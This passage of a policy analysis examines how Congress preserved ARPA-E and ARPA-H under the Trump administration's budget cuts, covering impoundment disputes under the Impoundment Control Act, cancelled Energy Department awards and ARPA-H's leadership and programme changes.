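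The bill then goes to the Senate, where a minority can block a vote on most bills unless 60 of the 100 members agree to end debate. Republicans never held more than 53 seats during the four attempts at abolition, so they needed Democratic votes to pass a spending bill. The Senate passed the FY2018 law by 65 votes to 32, with more Democrats than Republicans in favour. Democrats did not control everything in that law, but they could withhold their votes from a bill that ended programmes they cared about.

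The Senate can get around the 60-vote rule through reconciliation, a procedure that lets it pass some tax and spending laws with a simple majority. Republicans used it in July 2025 to cancel unobligated energy money from the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 climate and energy law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). But reconciliation has strict limits, and Congress does not normally use it to set the yearly budgets of agencies like ARPA-E.

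The president can veto a budget that keeps the agency, but Congress usually combines many agencies' budgets into one bill. The FY2018 bill covered about $1.3 trillion of spending, and ARPA-E's share was less than 0.03 per cent. To block that money, Trump would have had to veto the whole bill and risk shutting down much of the government. He did threaten a veto on the morning he signed it, but over immigration and his planned border wall.

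Delays in passing appropriations also tend to keep an agency alive, because continuing resolutions continue its existing funding. ARPA-E operated under them for almost half of FY2018, while the House and Senate disagreed about whether it should exist. It operated under them again for all of FY2025, which kept its budget at $460 million.

This protection depends on Congress passing the temporary law, and Congress can set funding at a lower level. If it passes nothing, agencies get no new money, as happened for 43 days in October and November 2025. ARPA-E can continue for a while on money left over from earlier years, but a long gap would delay new programmes.

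All of this makes abolition hard even when one party controls the presidency and Congress. Lewis found that agencies face about twice the usual risk under those conditions, which ARPA-E faced in 2017 and 2018. Disagreement among Republicans protected it then, which a count of seats would not have predicted. ARPA-E was also not clearly a Democratic creation, since a Democratic Congress passed its founding law but a Republican president, George W. Bush, signed it.

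The same obstacles do much less to prevent a cut. A subcommittee that would never close an agency may reduce its budget to pay for something else. Senators in the minority can accept a smaller ARPA-E in exchange for a concession they value more. After Congress cuts the budget, the next continuing resolution extends the lower amount. That default was $460 million in FY2025 and is $350 million in FY2027.

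### Smaller requests and a real cut

ARPA-E's budget peaked at $470 million in FY2023. It had fallen to $460 million by the time Trump returned to office, so it had stopped growing before his second set of proposals.

For FY2026 the administration requested $200 million for ARPA-E, a cut of 57 per cent. As of December 2025, the Senate's draft provided $414 million and the House bill $350 million (Holland & Knight, 2025). The final law, which Trump signed on 23 January 2026, used the House figure. This was $150 million more than the request but $110 million less than the year before. Almeida (2026), in *ARPA-E Survives Proposed 57% Cut but Loses $110M in Energy Research Funding*, described the result as painful but far better than the president's proposal.

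The House cut ARPA-E, which had shared in the funding gains of 2018, as part of broader cuts to energy research. Its bill reduced the agency's budget by 24 per cent from FY2025, fossil energy by 21 per cent, the electricity office by 20 per cent, and renewable energy and efficiency by almost half, while nuclear energy gained 18 per cent. Total spending in the final energy and water law rose by about 1 per cent, so the cuts reflected a shift in Congress's priorities away from several kinds of energy research, not simply a shortage of money.

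The FY2027 request, published in April 2026, was again about $200 million, which would cut the budget by a further 43 per cent. The engineering society ASME's *President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of Energy* describes a plan to concentrate the agency's funding on the administration's priorities, including AI, fusion fuels and critical minerals. Researchers in those fields might do better at a smaller ARPA-E than at the larger one of 2023, but others would face both a smaller budget and a narrower range of subjects.

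That spring the House Appropriations Committee recommended $300 million for ARPA-E. This was $100 million more than the administration requested but $50 million less than the agency received for FY2026, according to a comparison of science budgets by AGU (2026), a society of earth and space scientists. The committee accepted some of the administration's other proposals in full, including the proposal to provide no money for wind and solar energy research.

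The Senate moved more slowly. *Energy, enviro spending work teeters in the Senate* (Picon, 2026) reports that its appropriators were still stuck on the full-year bills in late July. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft energy and water bill on 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year began. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that the Senate drafts stay close to FY2026 levels across most civilian research. If ARPA-E follows that pattern, its final budget will probably fall between $300 million and $350 million.

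In early December 2026, the government was running on a continuing resolution, a temporary budget due to expire on December 11 (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). Lawmakers had until then to pass a full budget or extend the temporary one.

### Whether Congress saved ARPA-E

Congress clearly kept ARPA-E alive in the narrow sense. Trump asked for the agency's abolition four times, and without new appropriations it would have closed within a few years. The Senate's refusal to abolish it in 2017 was especially important because the House had already agreed to do so. In later years both chambers proposed to keep the agency, so its survival was less in doubt.

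Four failed attempts do not prove that abolition was impossible. If each attempt had a one-in-four chance of success, independent of the others, all four would still fail about 32 per cent of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). Conditions were also unusually favourable to ARPA-E, because Congress raised federal spending limits for all four years. Nobody knows whether the agency would have survived a determined attempt in a year when keeping it meant closing something else.

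Congress saved ARPA-E, but the agency can now pay for less research than it could when Trump first proposed to end it. It received $350 million for FY2026, and would have needed roughly $400 million to buy as much as its $306 million could in FY2017. Even before allowing for inflation, the FY2026 budget was slightly smaller than the one for FY2018.

One explanation is that a moderate request is more likely to produce a cut than an extreme one. If the president proposes zero, members of Congress have to decide whether the agency should exist, and most think it should. If the president proposes $200 million, they can reject that figure and still reduce the budget. The evidence for this is limited. The two approaches came at different times, and the House may have wanted a smaller ARPA-E whatever the president asked for. The House also agreed to zero in FY2018, which counts against this explanation.

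A series of compromises can do serious damage. Suppose a president requests $200 million every year, and Congress always cuts the current budget by 40 per cent of the gap between the two. An agency that starts with $460 million would have $356 million after one year, $294 million after two and about $234 million after four. It would have lost nearly half its budget even though Congress rejected the president's request every time. The actual cut for FY2026 was very close to the first year's cut in this example. The House's proposal for FY2027 would cut a smaller share of the gap, about a third.

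As usual with such cuts, the loss falls mainly on programmes that have not yet begun. ARPA-E has often spent about $30 million on a programme, so the $110 million it lost in FY2026 would have paid for three or four.

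## How an administration can hold back money that Congress has voted

An appropriation allows an agency to spend money, but researchers receive nothing until officials take several more steps. The administration controls those steps, so it can slow or stop an agency's work without persuading Congress to cut the budget.

### From appropriation to payment

After Congress votes money for ARPA-E, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, must apportion it, which means releasing it to the Department of Energy for a stated period or purpose. The department then allots it to ARPA-E. ARPA-E cannot spend the money until both have acted.

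A programme director next designs a programme and publishes a solicitation, or call for applications. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, describes the selection process in *New Process to Review Financial Assistance for Research Projects Created Uncertainty* (2018). Applicants first send a short concept paper, and ARPA-E encourages some of them to prepare a full application, which often runs to more than 100 pages. Outside experts score the applications, a small panel recommends the best, and the agency's director usually makes the final choice. An administration can hold back the money at this stage by telling ARPA-E not to publish the solicitation, or by leaving it without enough staff to write one.

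After ARPA-E selects a team, the two still have to agree on a budget and technical milestones, which the agency tries to do within about 100 days. The government has no obligation to pay until they finish. Before then, the Department of Energy can halt the talks, and a team that has started work early may never be reimbursed.

After the award begins, the team does the research and sends invoices. Officials can still pay late, order the team to stop work, or terminate the award. Recipients of other Energy Department awards complained of frozen projects and late payments in 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *One Year into the Trump Administration*.

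### The Impoundment Control Act

Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974, after President Nixon refused to spend money on programmes he opposed. Under the Act, the executive must by default obligate the money Congress appropriates. A president who wants to withhold some of it must send Congress a "special message" giving the amount, the reasons and the likely effects.

The president can send Congress a message proposing a deferral, which postpones spending. The Impoundment Control Act allows this only to prepare for contingencies, to save money through efficiency or changed requirements, or where another law specifically permits it. An administration cannot defer money just because it dislikes a programme. It must also release the money early enough for the agency to obligate it sensibly before it expires.

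To cancel money permanently, the president must propose a rescission, and may do so for any reason. The administration can then withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the proposal. Long recesses do not count towards the 45 days, so the actual wait can be much longer. If Congress has not passed a law cancelling the money by the end of that period, the administration must release it.

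GAO reviews each message and tells Congress about any withholding that the president failed to report. It can also sue for the money's release, but in the Act's first fifty years it brought only one such case, in 1975. The Act sets no penalty for officials who break it.

If a president proposes a rescission in late August and withholds money that expires on 30 September, the money expires before the 45-day period ends, even though Congress never agreed to cancel it. Critics call this a "pocket rescission". President Trump used one in August 2025 for about $4.9 billion, mostly foreign aid.

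OMB argues that the Act allows a president to propose a rescission at any time and withhold the money for the full 45 days. GAO argues that a president cannot use this temporary power to cancel funding without a vote in Congress. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration keep $4 billion of the money frozen while a lawsuit continued. The court did not finally decide whether late requests are lawful, but it thought the Act probably barred the aid groups in that case from suing as they had. If that view holds, enforcement will depend much more on GAO and Congress.

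Some of Trump's officials, including OMB's director, Russell Vought, go further and argue that the Act is unconstitutional. They say an appropriation is an upper limit, and a president who can do the job for less should be free to do so. Opponents reply that the Constitution gives Congress control of spending and requires the president to carry out the laws faithfully, including spending laws. The Supreme Court ruled against Nixon in 1975 over money for water pollution control, but it relied on the wording of the water pollution law, so the constitutional question remained open.

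ARPA-E has some protection from late rescission requests because its research money never expires. Its money for salaries, travel and other running costs, which was $29 million of its $306 million for FY2017, normally expires after two years. A pocket rescission of that money could leave the agency with too few people to award its research funds.

### The $91 million withheld in 2017

Trump's detailed FY2018 request, published on 23 May 2017, also dealt with money that ARPA-E already had. It asked Congress to cancel about $46 million of this and to set aside another $45 million for closing the agency by mid-2019. Congress had agreed to neither, but the Energy Department told ARPA-E to hold back the whole $91 million, about 30 per cent of the agency's budget for that year. The president sent Congress no special message about withholding the money.

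GAO received an inquiry about the money in mid-September. House Science Committee Democrats' *GAO Finds Trump Administration Illegally withheld ARPA-E Funds* (2017) credits Eddie Bernice Johnson, the committee's senior Democrat, with prompting the investigation. ARPA-E officials confirmed that they were withholding the money on the department's instructions. On 28 September GAO took its concerns to the department's lawyers, who explained the Act to the officials responsible, and those officials made the money available again.

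The department's acting general counsel described the episode as "limited oral conversations" about whether to withhold money. GAO's *Impoundment of the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy Appropriation* (12 December 2017) concluded that the department's instruction had led ARPA-E to break the law. GAO did not send Congress a formal report under the Act, because ARPA-E could already use the money.

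OMB calls a request of this kind a "cancellation proposal" and treats it as separate from a rescission under the Act. But OMB's own guidance told agencies not to withhold money while Congress considered such a proposal. GAO had found the same fault in 2006, when agencies under President George W. Bush held back more than $470 million from 12 programmes for about two months.

ARPA-E lost time but no money, because the $91 million had no expiry date. If the money had expired at the end of the fiscal year, the agency would have had about two weeks left to obligate it when GAO received the inquiry.

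### A delay that GAO found lawful

Another delay that year affected ARPA-E's researchers more directly. On 6 April 2017 the department's deputy chief of staff orally told the agency to stop negotiating awards. In May the department began a formal review of all its new funding. Reviewers considered whether Congress had asked for the work, whether it fitted the new administration's priorities and whether private companies were already paying for it.

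By 25 August they had approved $265 million of ARPA-E's funding, 93 per cent of what they reviewed. They recommended cancelling one planned programme, on lifelike three-dimensional images that might let more people work from home, partly because companies were already funding the technology.

GAO found that this delay did not break the Act, because the department was checking how to use the money and did not intend to withhold it. The $91 million, by contrast, had not been assigned to any award. Representative Marcy Kaptur later complained that the department broke the law by paying ARPA-E grants late, but she seems to have confused the two episodes.

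New leaders have reasonable grounds for such a review, because they are responsible for money spent under them and may spot duplication that their predecessors missed. Department officials told GAO they had found several offices planning similar work, for example on energy storage and cybersecurity. They also decided early to honour awards to teams that ARPA-E had already selected.

But the teams were generally not told about that decision. ARPA-E asked three times what it could tell them and drafted a message, but never got permission to send it. GAO interviewed ten of the 68 affected teams, too few to represent them all. All ten expected that they might have to extend their timetables, and nine had put off hiring. One company laid off two of its 15 staff, and several others left. Another team missed two months of a three-month planting season and would have lost a year of data if the wait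 had been slightly longer.

The department held its next review earlier, before ARPA-E published its solicitations. This was kinder to applicants, who would no longer win a competition and then wait to hear whether the award would stand. It also made interference harder to notice, because research teams can't complain about losing awards that were never advertised.

### Why delay hurts temporary teams most

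A permanent laboratory usually has a core budget and several sources of income, so if one award is late, its managers can move people to other work, as four of the teams in GAO's interviews did. A team assembled for a single award may have no other money to pay its members during a delay. Its engineers then find other jobs, and the team may have to recruit and train new people when the money arrives.

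Delay also uses up a programme director's term. Suppose a director has a three-year term, spends 12 months designing a programme and choosing projects, and then needs four months to negotiate the awards. That leaves 20 months to steer the research. A five-month stop cuts this by a quarter, to 15 months, unless the agency renews the director's term. The same delay would use up about 4 per cent of a laboratory manager's ten-year plan.

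A later start can also make it harder for a start-up to raise private money. One team told GAO that investors in its field were most active in the autumn, so it might miss a funding round if its first results were late. A short delay in public funding could then leave the start-up waiting much longer for private investment.

### Cancelled awards across the Energy Department

In Trump's second term the department went beyond delaying new awards and cancelled many it had already signed. *DOE's 2025 in Review* (Kizer, Smith and colleagues, 2026) counted 345 cancelled awards worth $11.08 billion in the year from 20 January 2025. Over the same period the department selected only 30 new awards, worth $3.58 billion, almost all of it for nuclear energy. The review was written for the EFI Foundation, a research group led by Ernest Moniz, who was energy secretary under President Obama.

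These figures cover the whole department, and the largest projects were industrial plants and hydrogen networks, unlike ARPA-E's early research. They still matter to ARPA-E's researchers because they show that a signed award offers less protection than it once seemed to. According to the EFI Foundation, the department had already obligated $8.8 billion of the $11.08 billion. More than 70 per cent of that $8.8 billion has no expiry date, so the department keeps it until it spends it on something else or Congress moves it.

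Other counts are higher. *Six Months Later*, published by the environmental group NRDC, cites former department staff who counted 356 awards worth $12.5 billion. Some reports put the total at around 650 awards and $24 billion, but they include a list that circulated in October 2025, which the department never formally issued.

The department also committed little of its remaining money. Kizer and colleagues estimate that its science and energy innovation offices obligated $1.6 billion in 2025, about 2 per cent of the roughly $80 billion available. That share had been close to 90 per cent before 2022 and between 28 and 38 per cent from 2022 to 2024. Much of the fall came before Trump returned to office, after the 2021 infrastructure law gave the department money faster than its staff could award it.

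The 2 per cent figure may exaggerate the rest of the fall. It covers the Office of Science, which had a budget of more than $8 billion in 2025 and supports national laboratories that kept operating, so it may leave out some spending that the earlier figures included. The number of funding calls is easier to interpret. The department issued or announced 15 in the year, compared with at least 70 in the first year of the Obama, Biden and first Trump administrations. However, the 15 calls offered more money in total than the calls in Trump's first year in office.

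Some of the slowdown may simply have come from a loss of staff. About 3,050 employees, nearly a fifth of the department's federal staff, left through a resignation scheme in 2025. An administration can slow spending by cutting staff for other reasons. This is a weak point in the Impoundment Control Act, which does not cover money left unspent through poor administration unless there is evidence that officials meant to withhold it.

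Activity recovered in early 2026. The EFI Foundation's *Is DOE Open for Business?* (2026) reports that new awards in the first quarter were worth more than double the total for all of 2025, and that hiring was nearly four times as fast. But new spending activity fell sharply again in the second quarter, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities*.

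### The argument over the cancellations

The Department of Energy defended its largest round of cancellations, 321 awards in October 2025, as good management. Its announcement, *Energy Department Announces Termination of 223 Projects, Saving Over $7.5 Billion* (2025), describes individual reviews that found the projects were uneconomic or did too little to meet the country's energy needs. About a quarter of the awards dated from the weeks between the 2024 election and Trump's inauguration, and the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that officials had rushed many awards through with poor paperwork. Recipients had 30 days to appeal.

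The department relied heavily on a federal rule that lets an agency end an award, under the award's terms, if the award no longer serves "program goals or agency priorities". Its defenders can argue that voters chose a government with a different energy policy, and that this government should not have to fund the old policy for four years.

Critics doubted that the reviews were mainly about economics. Latitude Media's *Which awards does DOE plan to cut?* reports that Vought announced the cuts on social media on the first day of a government shutdown, and that the recipients were concentrated in states led by Democrats. In January 2026 a federal judge in Washington ordered the department to restore nearly $28 million in grants. Latitude Media's *Most of the projects DOE canceled are still in limbo* reports that the judge found the administration had violated the constitutional guarantee of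 equal protection by choosing whose grants to cut based on where the recipients were.

That ruling covered only seven grants. According to the Federation of American Scientists, most recipients who challenge a termination have to use the Court of Federal Claims, which can order compensation but cannot restore the award. A large company may be able to wait six months or a year for a decision, but a start-up may run out of money first.

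In July 2025, GAO also found a new violation of the Impoundment Control Act. It decided that the department had delayed that year's money for energy improvements in school buildings, and that the delay was unlawful because it was made for policy reasons (GAO, *Application of the Impoundment Control Act to Renew America's Schools Program Appropriations*, 2025).

Congress responded in the FY2026 spending agreement by telling the department not to end awards because they no longer fit its priorities "without following the Department's published procedures". *Continued uncertainty* (2026), an analysis by the environmental group Clean Air Task Force (CATF), shows the full sentence. The department can therefore still end an award because its priorities have changed, as long as it follows those procedures. Kizer and colleagues leave out this condition when they quote the instruction, and many summaries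 also make the agreement sound more forceful than it is.

The clause is also in a statement accompanying the law, not in the law itself. The Senate's earlier bill would have made limits on terminations legally binding, but negotiators left them out, according to *Congress Passes Fiscal Year 2026 Energy Funding Bill* (Noll, Ross and colleagues, 2026). Agencies usually follow such statements because the same committees will write their next budget, but a researcher would struggle to enforce one in court.

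One binding rule survived, requiring the department to tell both appropriations committees at least three business days before it terminates an award worth more than $1 million. Members can use that time to object but cannot block the termination.

### What happened to ARPA-E's own awards

In October 2025 the Energy Department ended 321 awards from six offices. It named ARPA-E as one of the six, but did not say how many of the awards were ARPA-E's. In April 2026 it sent Congress a list of 1,951 awards, worth $23.9 billion, that it planned to "retain/modify". According to CATF, only five of them, worth $19.9 million, came from ARPA-E. Two of the five had been on the unofficial list of threatened awards the previous October.

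Those five awards cannot be all of ARPA-E's current work, because they average about $4 million each and the agency's FY2025 budget alone could pay for roughly a hundred of that size. The list also did not separate awards the department would leave alone from those it wanted to change, so even the five teams on it could not be sure their original plans were safe.

ARPA-E has continued to start new programmes. In 2026 its *High-Performance Optimized Recycled Nuclear Isotopes for Gen IV Reactors (HORNIG)* invited applications for research on recycling nuclear material for advanced reactors, and the agency ran a separate competition for early-career researchers. *ARPA-E Launches FASTER to Accelerate the Discovery of Breakthrough Energy Technologies* (Patel, 2026) reports that in early December the agency launched FASTER, which aims to speed up funding decisions on exploratory research outside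 its established programmes.

It is harder to tell whether ARPA-E has enough staff to run them. The count of 3,050 departures covers the whole department and does not show how many programme directors ARPA-E lost.

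## How ARPA-H kept its budget while its leaders and programmes changed

Congress cut ARPA-E's budget by almost a quarter for FY2026 but gave ARPA-H $1.5 billion, the same as in each of the previous three years. In the year before that decision, the Trump administration dismissed ARPA-H's director, ended some of its programmes and gave it new priorities.

### The argument over NIH

Politicians argued over who should control ARPA-H before it had any staff. The spending law of March 2022 put the agency in the health secretary's office but allowed the secretary, Xavier Becerra, to move it into the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Becerra did so within weeks, but ARPA-H's director would still report to the secretary.

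Supporters of the move said that a new agency would start faster if it could borrow NIH's lawyers, payroll and contracting systems, and would be less likely to pay for research NIH already funded. Opponents worried that it would pick up NIH's caution too. NIH relies on panels of scientists to rank proposals, and critics say these panels prefer safe work that builds on established results. In June 2022 the House voted by 336 to 85 for a bill to make ARPA-H a separate agency within the health department. The Senate's version left it in NIH, and so did the law that Congress passed that December.

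The House lost the argument over where to place ARPA-H but got most of what it wanted in practice. The agency has its own budget line, and legal safeguards keep it largely free of NIH's control. But those safeguards protect it only from NIH, and the pressure in 2025 came from the health secretary and the White House. The compromise had left ARPA-H directly under both.

### Budgets from FY2022 to FY2027

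ARPA-H gives the figures up to the FY2027 request in its budget justification for that year. The table shows them in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | President's request | House proposal | Senate proposal | Final appropriation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6,500 (Biden) | 3,000 | 2,400 | 1,000 |
| 2023 | 5,000 (Biden) | 2,750 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 2024 | 2,500 (Biden) | 500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
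| 2025 | 1,500 (Biden) | 500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 2026 | 945 (Trump) | 945 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 2027 | 945 (Trump) | Committee approved a bill in June 2026 | Committee released a draft in November 2026 | Not settled in early December 2026 |

The House tried to shrink ARPA-H before Trump returned to office. After Republicans took control of the chamber in January 2023, it proposed $500 million for both FY2024 and FY2025, a cut of two-thirds each time. The agency's founding statute authorises $500 million a year, so the House could argue that it was only following the law. The Senate proposed $1.5 billion for both years, and the final budget matched that figure each time.

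Trump requested $945 million for FY2026, a 37 per cent cut but still almost twice what the House had proposed a year earlier. In September 2025, a House subcommittee proposed the same amount as Trump, according to BioSpace's *Former DARPA Official Jackson Named ARPA-H Head*. The Senate, which Republicans now also controlled, proposed $1.5 billion for the third year running. Trump signed a law providing that amount on 3 February 2026.

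ARPA-H probably did better than ARPA-E that year because Congress was more willing to protect health research than energy research. It cut several kinds of energy research but rejected a proposal to cut NIH by about 40 per cent. A small agency in a popular area of spending has less need to defend its own budget. But ARPA-H's budget has stayed at $1.5 billion since FY2023, and inflation has probably reduced its value by somewhat under a tenth.

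The administration again asked for $945 million for FY2027. Senator Tammy Baldwin, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the health budget, called the cut "dead on arrival" (Robles, 2026, *Baldwin*). In June the House Appropriations Committee approved its health bill without Democratic support. This made the bill's passage by the full House uncertain, according to *News from the Hill* (2026), a bulletin from ACTS, an association of clinical researchers.

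The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own text on 16 November. Like the Senate's other drafts for civilian research, it probably stays close to FY2026 levels, or about $1.5 billion for ARPA-H. Ladyzhets (2026), in *Congress’ latest 2027 budget drafts mention Long COVID and ME*, expected Congress to push the negotiations into January, when newly elected members take their seats.

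### The first director's dismissal

The president appoints ARPA-H's director without a Senate vote. The post is meant to carry a four-year term, according to Inside Health Policy's *HHS agencies begin layoffs affecting thousands of probationary staff*. A director could therefore serve under two presidents, but a fixed term does not by itself stop a new president from dismissing the director early.

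In 2022 Biden chose Renee Wegrzyn, who had managed research projects at DARPA, as ARPA-H's director. She announced on 14 February 2025, less than four weeks after Trump's inauguration, that she had lost the job. She was a little over halfway through her term. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) did not criticise her work. A spokesperson quoted in Fierce Biotech's *ARPA-H director removed by Trump administration* said only that leadership often changes "to align with the incoming president's priorities".

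An elected government may reasonably want someone it trusts to run ARPA-H, but dismissing the director left the agency without a permanent head while its first programmes were still under way.

The deputy's post was empty too, because Susan Monarez had left to become acting head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to Fierce Biotech's *2 NIH leaders depart as White House cuts thousands of jobs*. HHS was also firing thousands of "probationary" staff, mostly recent recruits, who are easier to dismiss than established civil servants. Inside Health Policy pointed out that most of ARPA-H's employees would fall into this group because the agency was less than three years old.

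Jason Roos ran ARPA-H as acting director for more than half a year. In August 2025 its chief data officer, Alastair Thomson, resigned after its parent department, HHS, cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine contracts worth about $500 million. Fierce Biotech's *ARPA-H data chief departs over disagreement with mRNA vaccine rollback* quotes him calling the decision "the single most stupid thing they could be doing". The contracts were not ARPA-H's, and Thomson praised its work as he left. An agency can evidently lose senior people over its parent department's decisions about other programmes.

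HHS named Alicia Jackson ARPA-H's second director that autumn. She had been deputy director of DARPA's biology office and had founded a women's health company. The administration had replaced one DARPA veteran with another, which suggests it wanted to use the ARPA model rather than dismantle it.

### Slower spending

ARPA-H almost stopped launching programmes during the change of leadership. Research!America's *ARPA-H Initiatives at a Glance* (2026) lists 17 launches in 2024 and seven in 2025, with none between 19 December 2024 and 10 July 2025.

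The agency was also slow to commit its new money. It aims to obligate 60 per cent of each year's appropriation within the first year, but for FY2025 it obligated only 6.9 per cent, or about $104 million of $1.5 billion. Some of the delay came from Congress, which did not settle the FY2025 budget until March 2025, almost halfway through the fiscal year.

Researchers still received some money. ARPA-H normally has about three years to obligate an appropriation, and its breakdown of FY2025 spending adds up to roughly $1.17 billion, so it was probably still spending money from earlier years' budgets. A large unobligated balance is still a risk, as ARPA-E found in 2017.

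ARPA-H had 27 program managers in FY2025, more than the year before but short of its target of 50. By May 2026 it had more than 27 active programmes, so unless it had hired quickly, some managers were running more than one. The administration's request for FY2027 keeps the target of 50 but would cut the budget by more than a third. Staff costs would rise slightly, while the main category of research awards would fall by 38 per cent, from $856 million to $529 million.

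### Programmes that ended

In August 2025 the government ended several ARPA-H programmes. BioSpace puts the cancelled research at about $150 million, citing a Politico report based on eight anonymous sources. *ARPA-H Emerges as Top Longevity Agency Amid Funding and Staffing Fluctuations*, an article by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says three programmes were cancelled, on hospital cybersecurity, AI for medical imaging and preventive care, and Research!America gives their names.

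- **INDEX**, launched in November 2024, was to build an exchange where hospitals and companies could share medical images for training AI systems.
- **HEROES**, launched in January 2024, was to pay non-profit and other groups that reduced heart attacks, serious bleeding after childbirth and similar events in a chosen population.
- **UPGRADE**, launched in May 2024, was to develop software that finds and repairs security flaws in hospital equipment.

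HHS told reporters that ARPA-H constantly checks whether its programmes fit "Administration priorities" and the agency's role among other research funders. Under the ARPA model, by contrast, a project is stopped because its researchers have missed a milestone. INDEX was only nine months old and UPGRADE had not yet announced its teams, so neither had much of a track record to judge.

HHS's point about other funders is more persuasive. HEROES tested a way of paying for health care, and a sceptic could say that Medicare or private insurers should run such experiments. INDEX might have competed with companies that already sell imaging data. HHS did not make either argument in public, so outsiders can't tell whether it had them in mind.

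Political redirection does not explain what happened to INDEX very well either, because the new leadership was keen on medical AI and INDEX would have supplied data for it.

The third cancellation, of UPGRADE, did not last. ARPA-H's *News archive* dates the start of the programme's research to 20 November 2025, three months after it was reported cancelled. The agency chose ten teams and committed up to $43 million, according to ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats*. In 2024, SecurityWeek's *US to Invest $50 Million in Securing Hospitals Against Cyber Threats* had reported an original plan for $50 million.

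One of the ten teams confirmed its award in Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt researchers receive funding for ARPA-H UPGRADE project* (2026). Research!America mistakenly still listed UPGRADE as cancelled in May 2026. ARPA-H may have reversed the decision after Jackson arrived, or the first reports may have been too sweeping. If Politico's $150 million included UPGRADE, the lasting loss was closer to $100 million.

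### Layoffs and the hubs

ARPA-H laid off at least 15 employees, about 11 per cent of its staff, in the same week that Trump signed its FY2026 budget, according to ArentFox Schiff. A shortage of money cannot have been the reason. The agency estimates that it will have 132 full-time posts in 2026, only two fewer than in 2025, so it presumably planned to replace the people it laid off.

Much of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) fared worse than ARPA-H. Becker's Hospital Review's *Ranked* shows that the department's workforce fell by 19 per cent, from 92,620 employees in 2024 to 75,134 in December 2025.

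Another change that winter affected the network ARPA-H uses to reach many of its researchers. The agency had set up a hub near Boston to connect research teams with investors and another in Texas to work with patients and hospitals. It paid outside organisations to run them, and universities, companies and hospitals joined as "spokes". VentureWell, a non-profit that ran the Boston-area hub, says more than $370 million of ARPA-H's money reached spokes in the hub's second year (Schiller, in *Celebrating the Investor Catalyst Hub’s Second Year*).

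On 30 January 2026 ARPA-H ordered VentureWell to stop most of its work and gave notice that it intended to end their agreement "in large part or in full". Banker & Tradesman's *Feds Winding Down ARPA-H Research Hub in Cambridge* reports that seven members of Congress from Massachusetts called this "a profound mistake". One of their offices expected it to affect 59 people at the hub. ARPA-H replied that talk of closure was false and that it was only reviewing its contractors.

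On 20 February the agency ended its contracts with the organisations running its two hubs, but said it would keep the network, with offices in Dallas and Boston, and work directly with the spokes (Skinner). A research team attached to a hub kept its award but lost the people who had been introducing it to investors.

### Redirection or ordinary turnover

ARPA-H would have changed what it funds under any president. Its program managers serve terms of three to six years, and the first arrived in spring 2023, so some would have been leaving by 2026 and their replacements would have brought new programmes. It is harder to judge how much of the change since January 2025 goes beyond this turnover.

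The table gives a rough count of programmes, based on Research!America's list. It leaves out hubs, competitions and single projects, and counts UPGRADE as an active programme that began in 2024.

| | Launched before Trump's return | Launched from then to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes | 23 | 16 |
| Still active in May 2026 | 21 | 16 |
| Description mentions AI or machine learning | 3 | 5 |
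| Mainly about cancer | 3 | 1 |

The new administration kept 21 of the 23 programmes it inherited. ARPA-H promises to stop weak projects early, so it might well have ended two programmes in that time without any political pressure. The list does not show whether ARPA-H dropped teams or cut budgets within the remaining programmes, so fewer than 21 may have carried on as planned.

Nearly all the new launches came after October 2025. The newest entries in that month's edition of Research!America's *ARPA-H Initiatives at a Glance* (2025) were two programmes on genetic medicines and one on repairing brain damage. Seven months later, the list had 13 more entries. Programme managers usually need many months to design a programme, so Jackson probably inherited drafts of some of these.

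The subjects did shift towards AI, which is part of five of the 16 newer programmes, compared with three of the 23 older ones. ADVOCATE, launched in January 2026, aims to produce an AI agent, authorised by the Food and Drug Administration, that can advise heart patients at any hour. The agency put $62 million into it in September, and Hughes (2026) notes in *ARPA-H to invest $62M to build agentic AI agent for heart care* that the programme could create a route to approval for later medical AI.

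These numbers are small, though, and they leave out some earlier AI work, including a 2024 project to check the accuracy of medical chatbots. AI also improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, so program managers under a different government would surely have proposed more AI projects too.

ARPA-H's turn towards longevity began under Biden. PROSPR, which ArentFox Schiff presents as the centre of the agency's work on ageing, dates from 19 December 2024, a month before Trump took office. Its researchers are looking for biological signs of ageing that they can measure within a few years, so that trials of treatments need not last decades. The agency plans further work on rejuvenating and replacing organs for FY2027.

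ARPA-H's chronic disease work is partly existing research under a new label. The agency's budget justification lists chronic disease first among five "focus areas" tied to the "Make America Healthy Again" agenda, and gives six efforts as examples of this work. Three of them, two on the lymphatic system and one on immune cells, started in spring and summer 2024, under the previous administration.

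ARPA-H has more visibly relabelled PARADIGM, a plan for vehicles that bring hospital-level care to remote places. It announced the programme in January 2024 as a way to reduce health disparities in rural areas, and now lists it under "America-Made Manufacturing & Rural Access". Researchers on a project like this may notice little difference beyond the wording of their reports, and relabelling can be a sensible way for an agency to protect work it already believes in.

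Other launches follow the government's wishes more closely. STOMP, launched in April 2026, studies microplastics in the body, a favourite concern of the health secretary's supporters. That September, HHS launched SURPASS through ARPA-H to change how researchers design and run clinical trials (HHS, 2026). Jensen (2026), in *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials*, links SURPASS to competition from China and to the department's thinking about dropping the traditional phases of drug testing. With SURPASS, ARPA-H is helping to carry out its parent department's policy, which is quite different from a program manager finding a neglected problem.

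ARPA-H has not followed HHS in everything. In September 2025, less than two months after HHS cancelled the mRNA vaccine contracts, ARPA-H launched GIVE, a programme to make RNA-based medicines cheaper to produce. Its 2023 programme on broadly effective vaccines was still active in May 2026.

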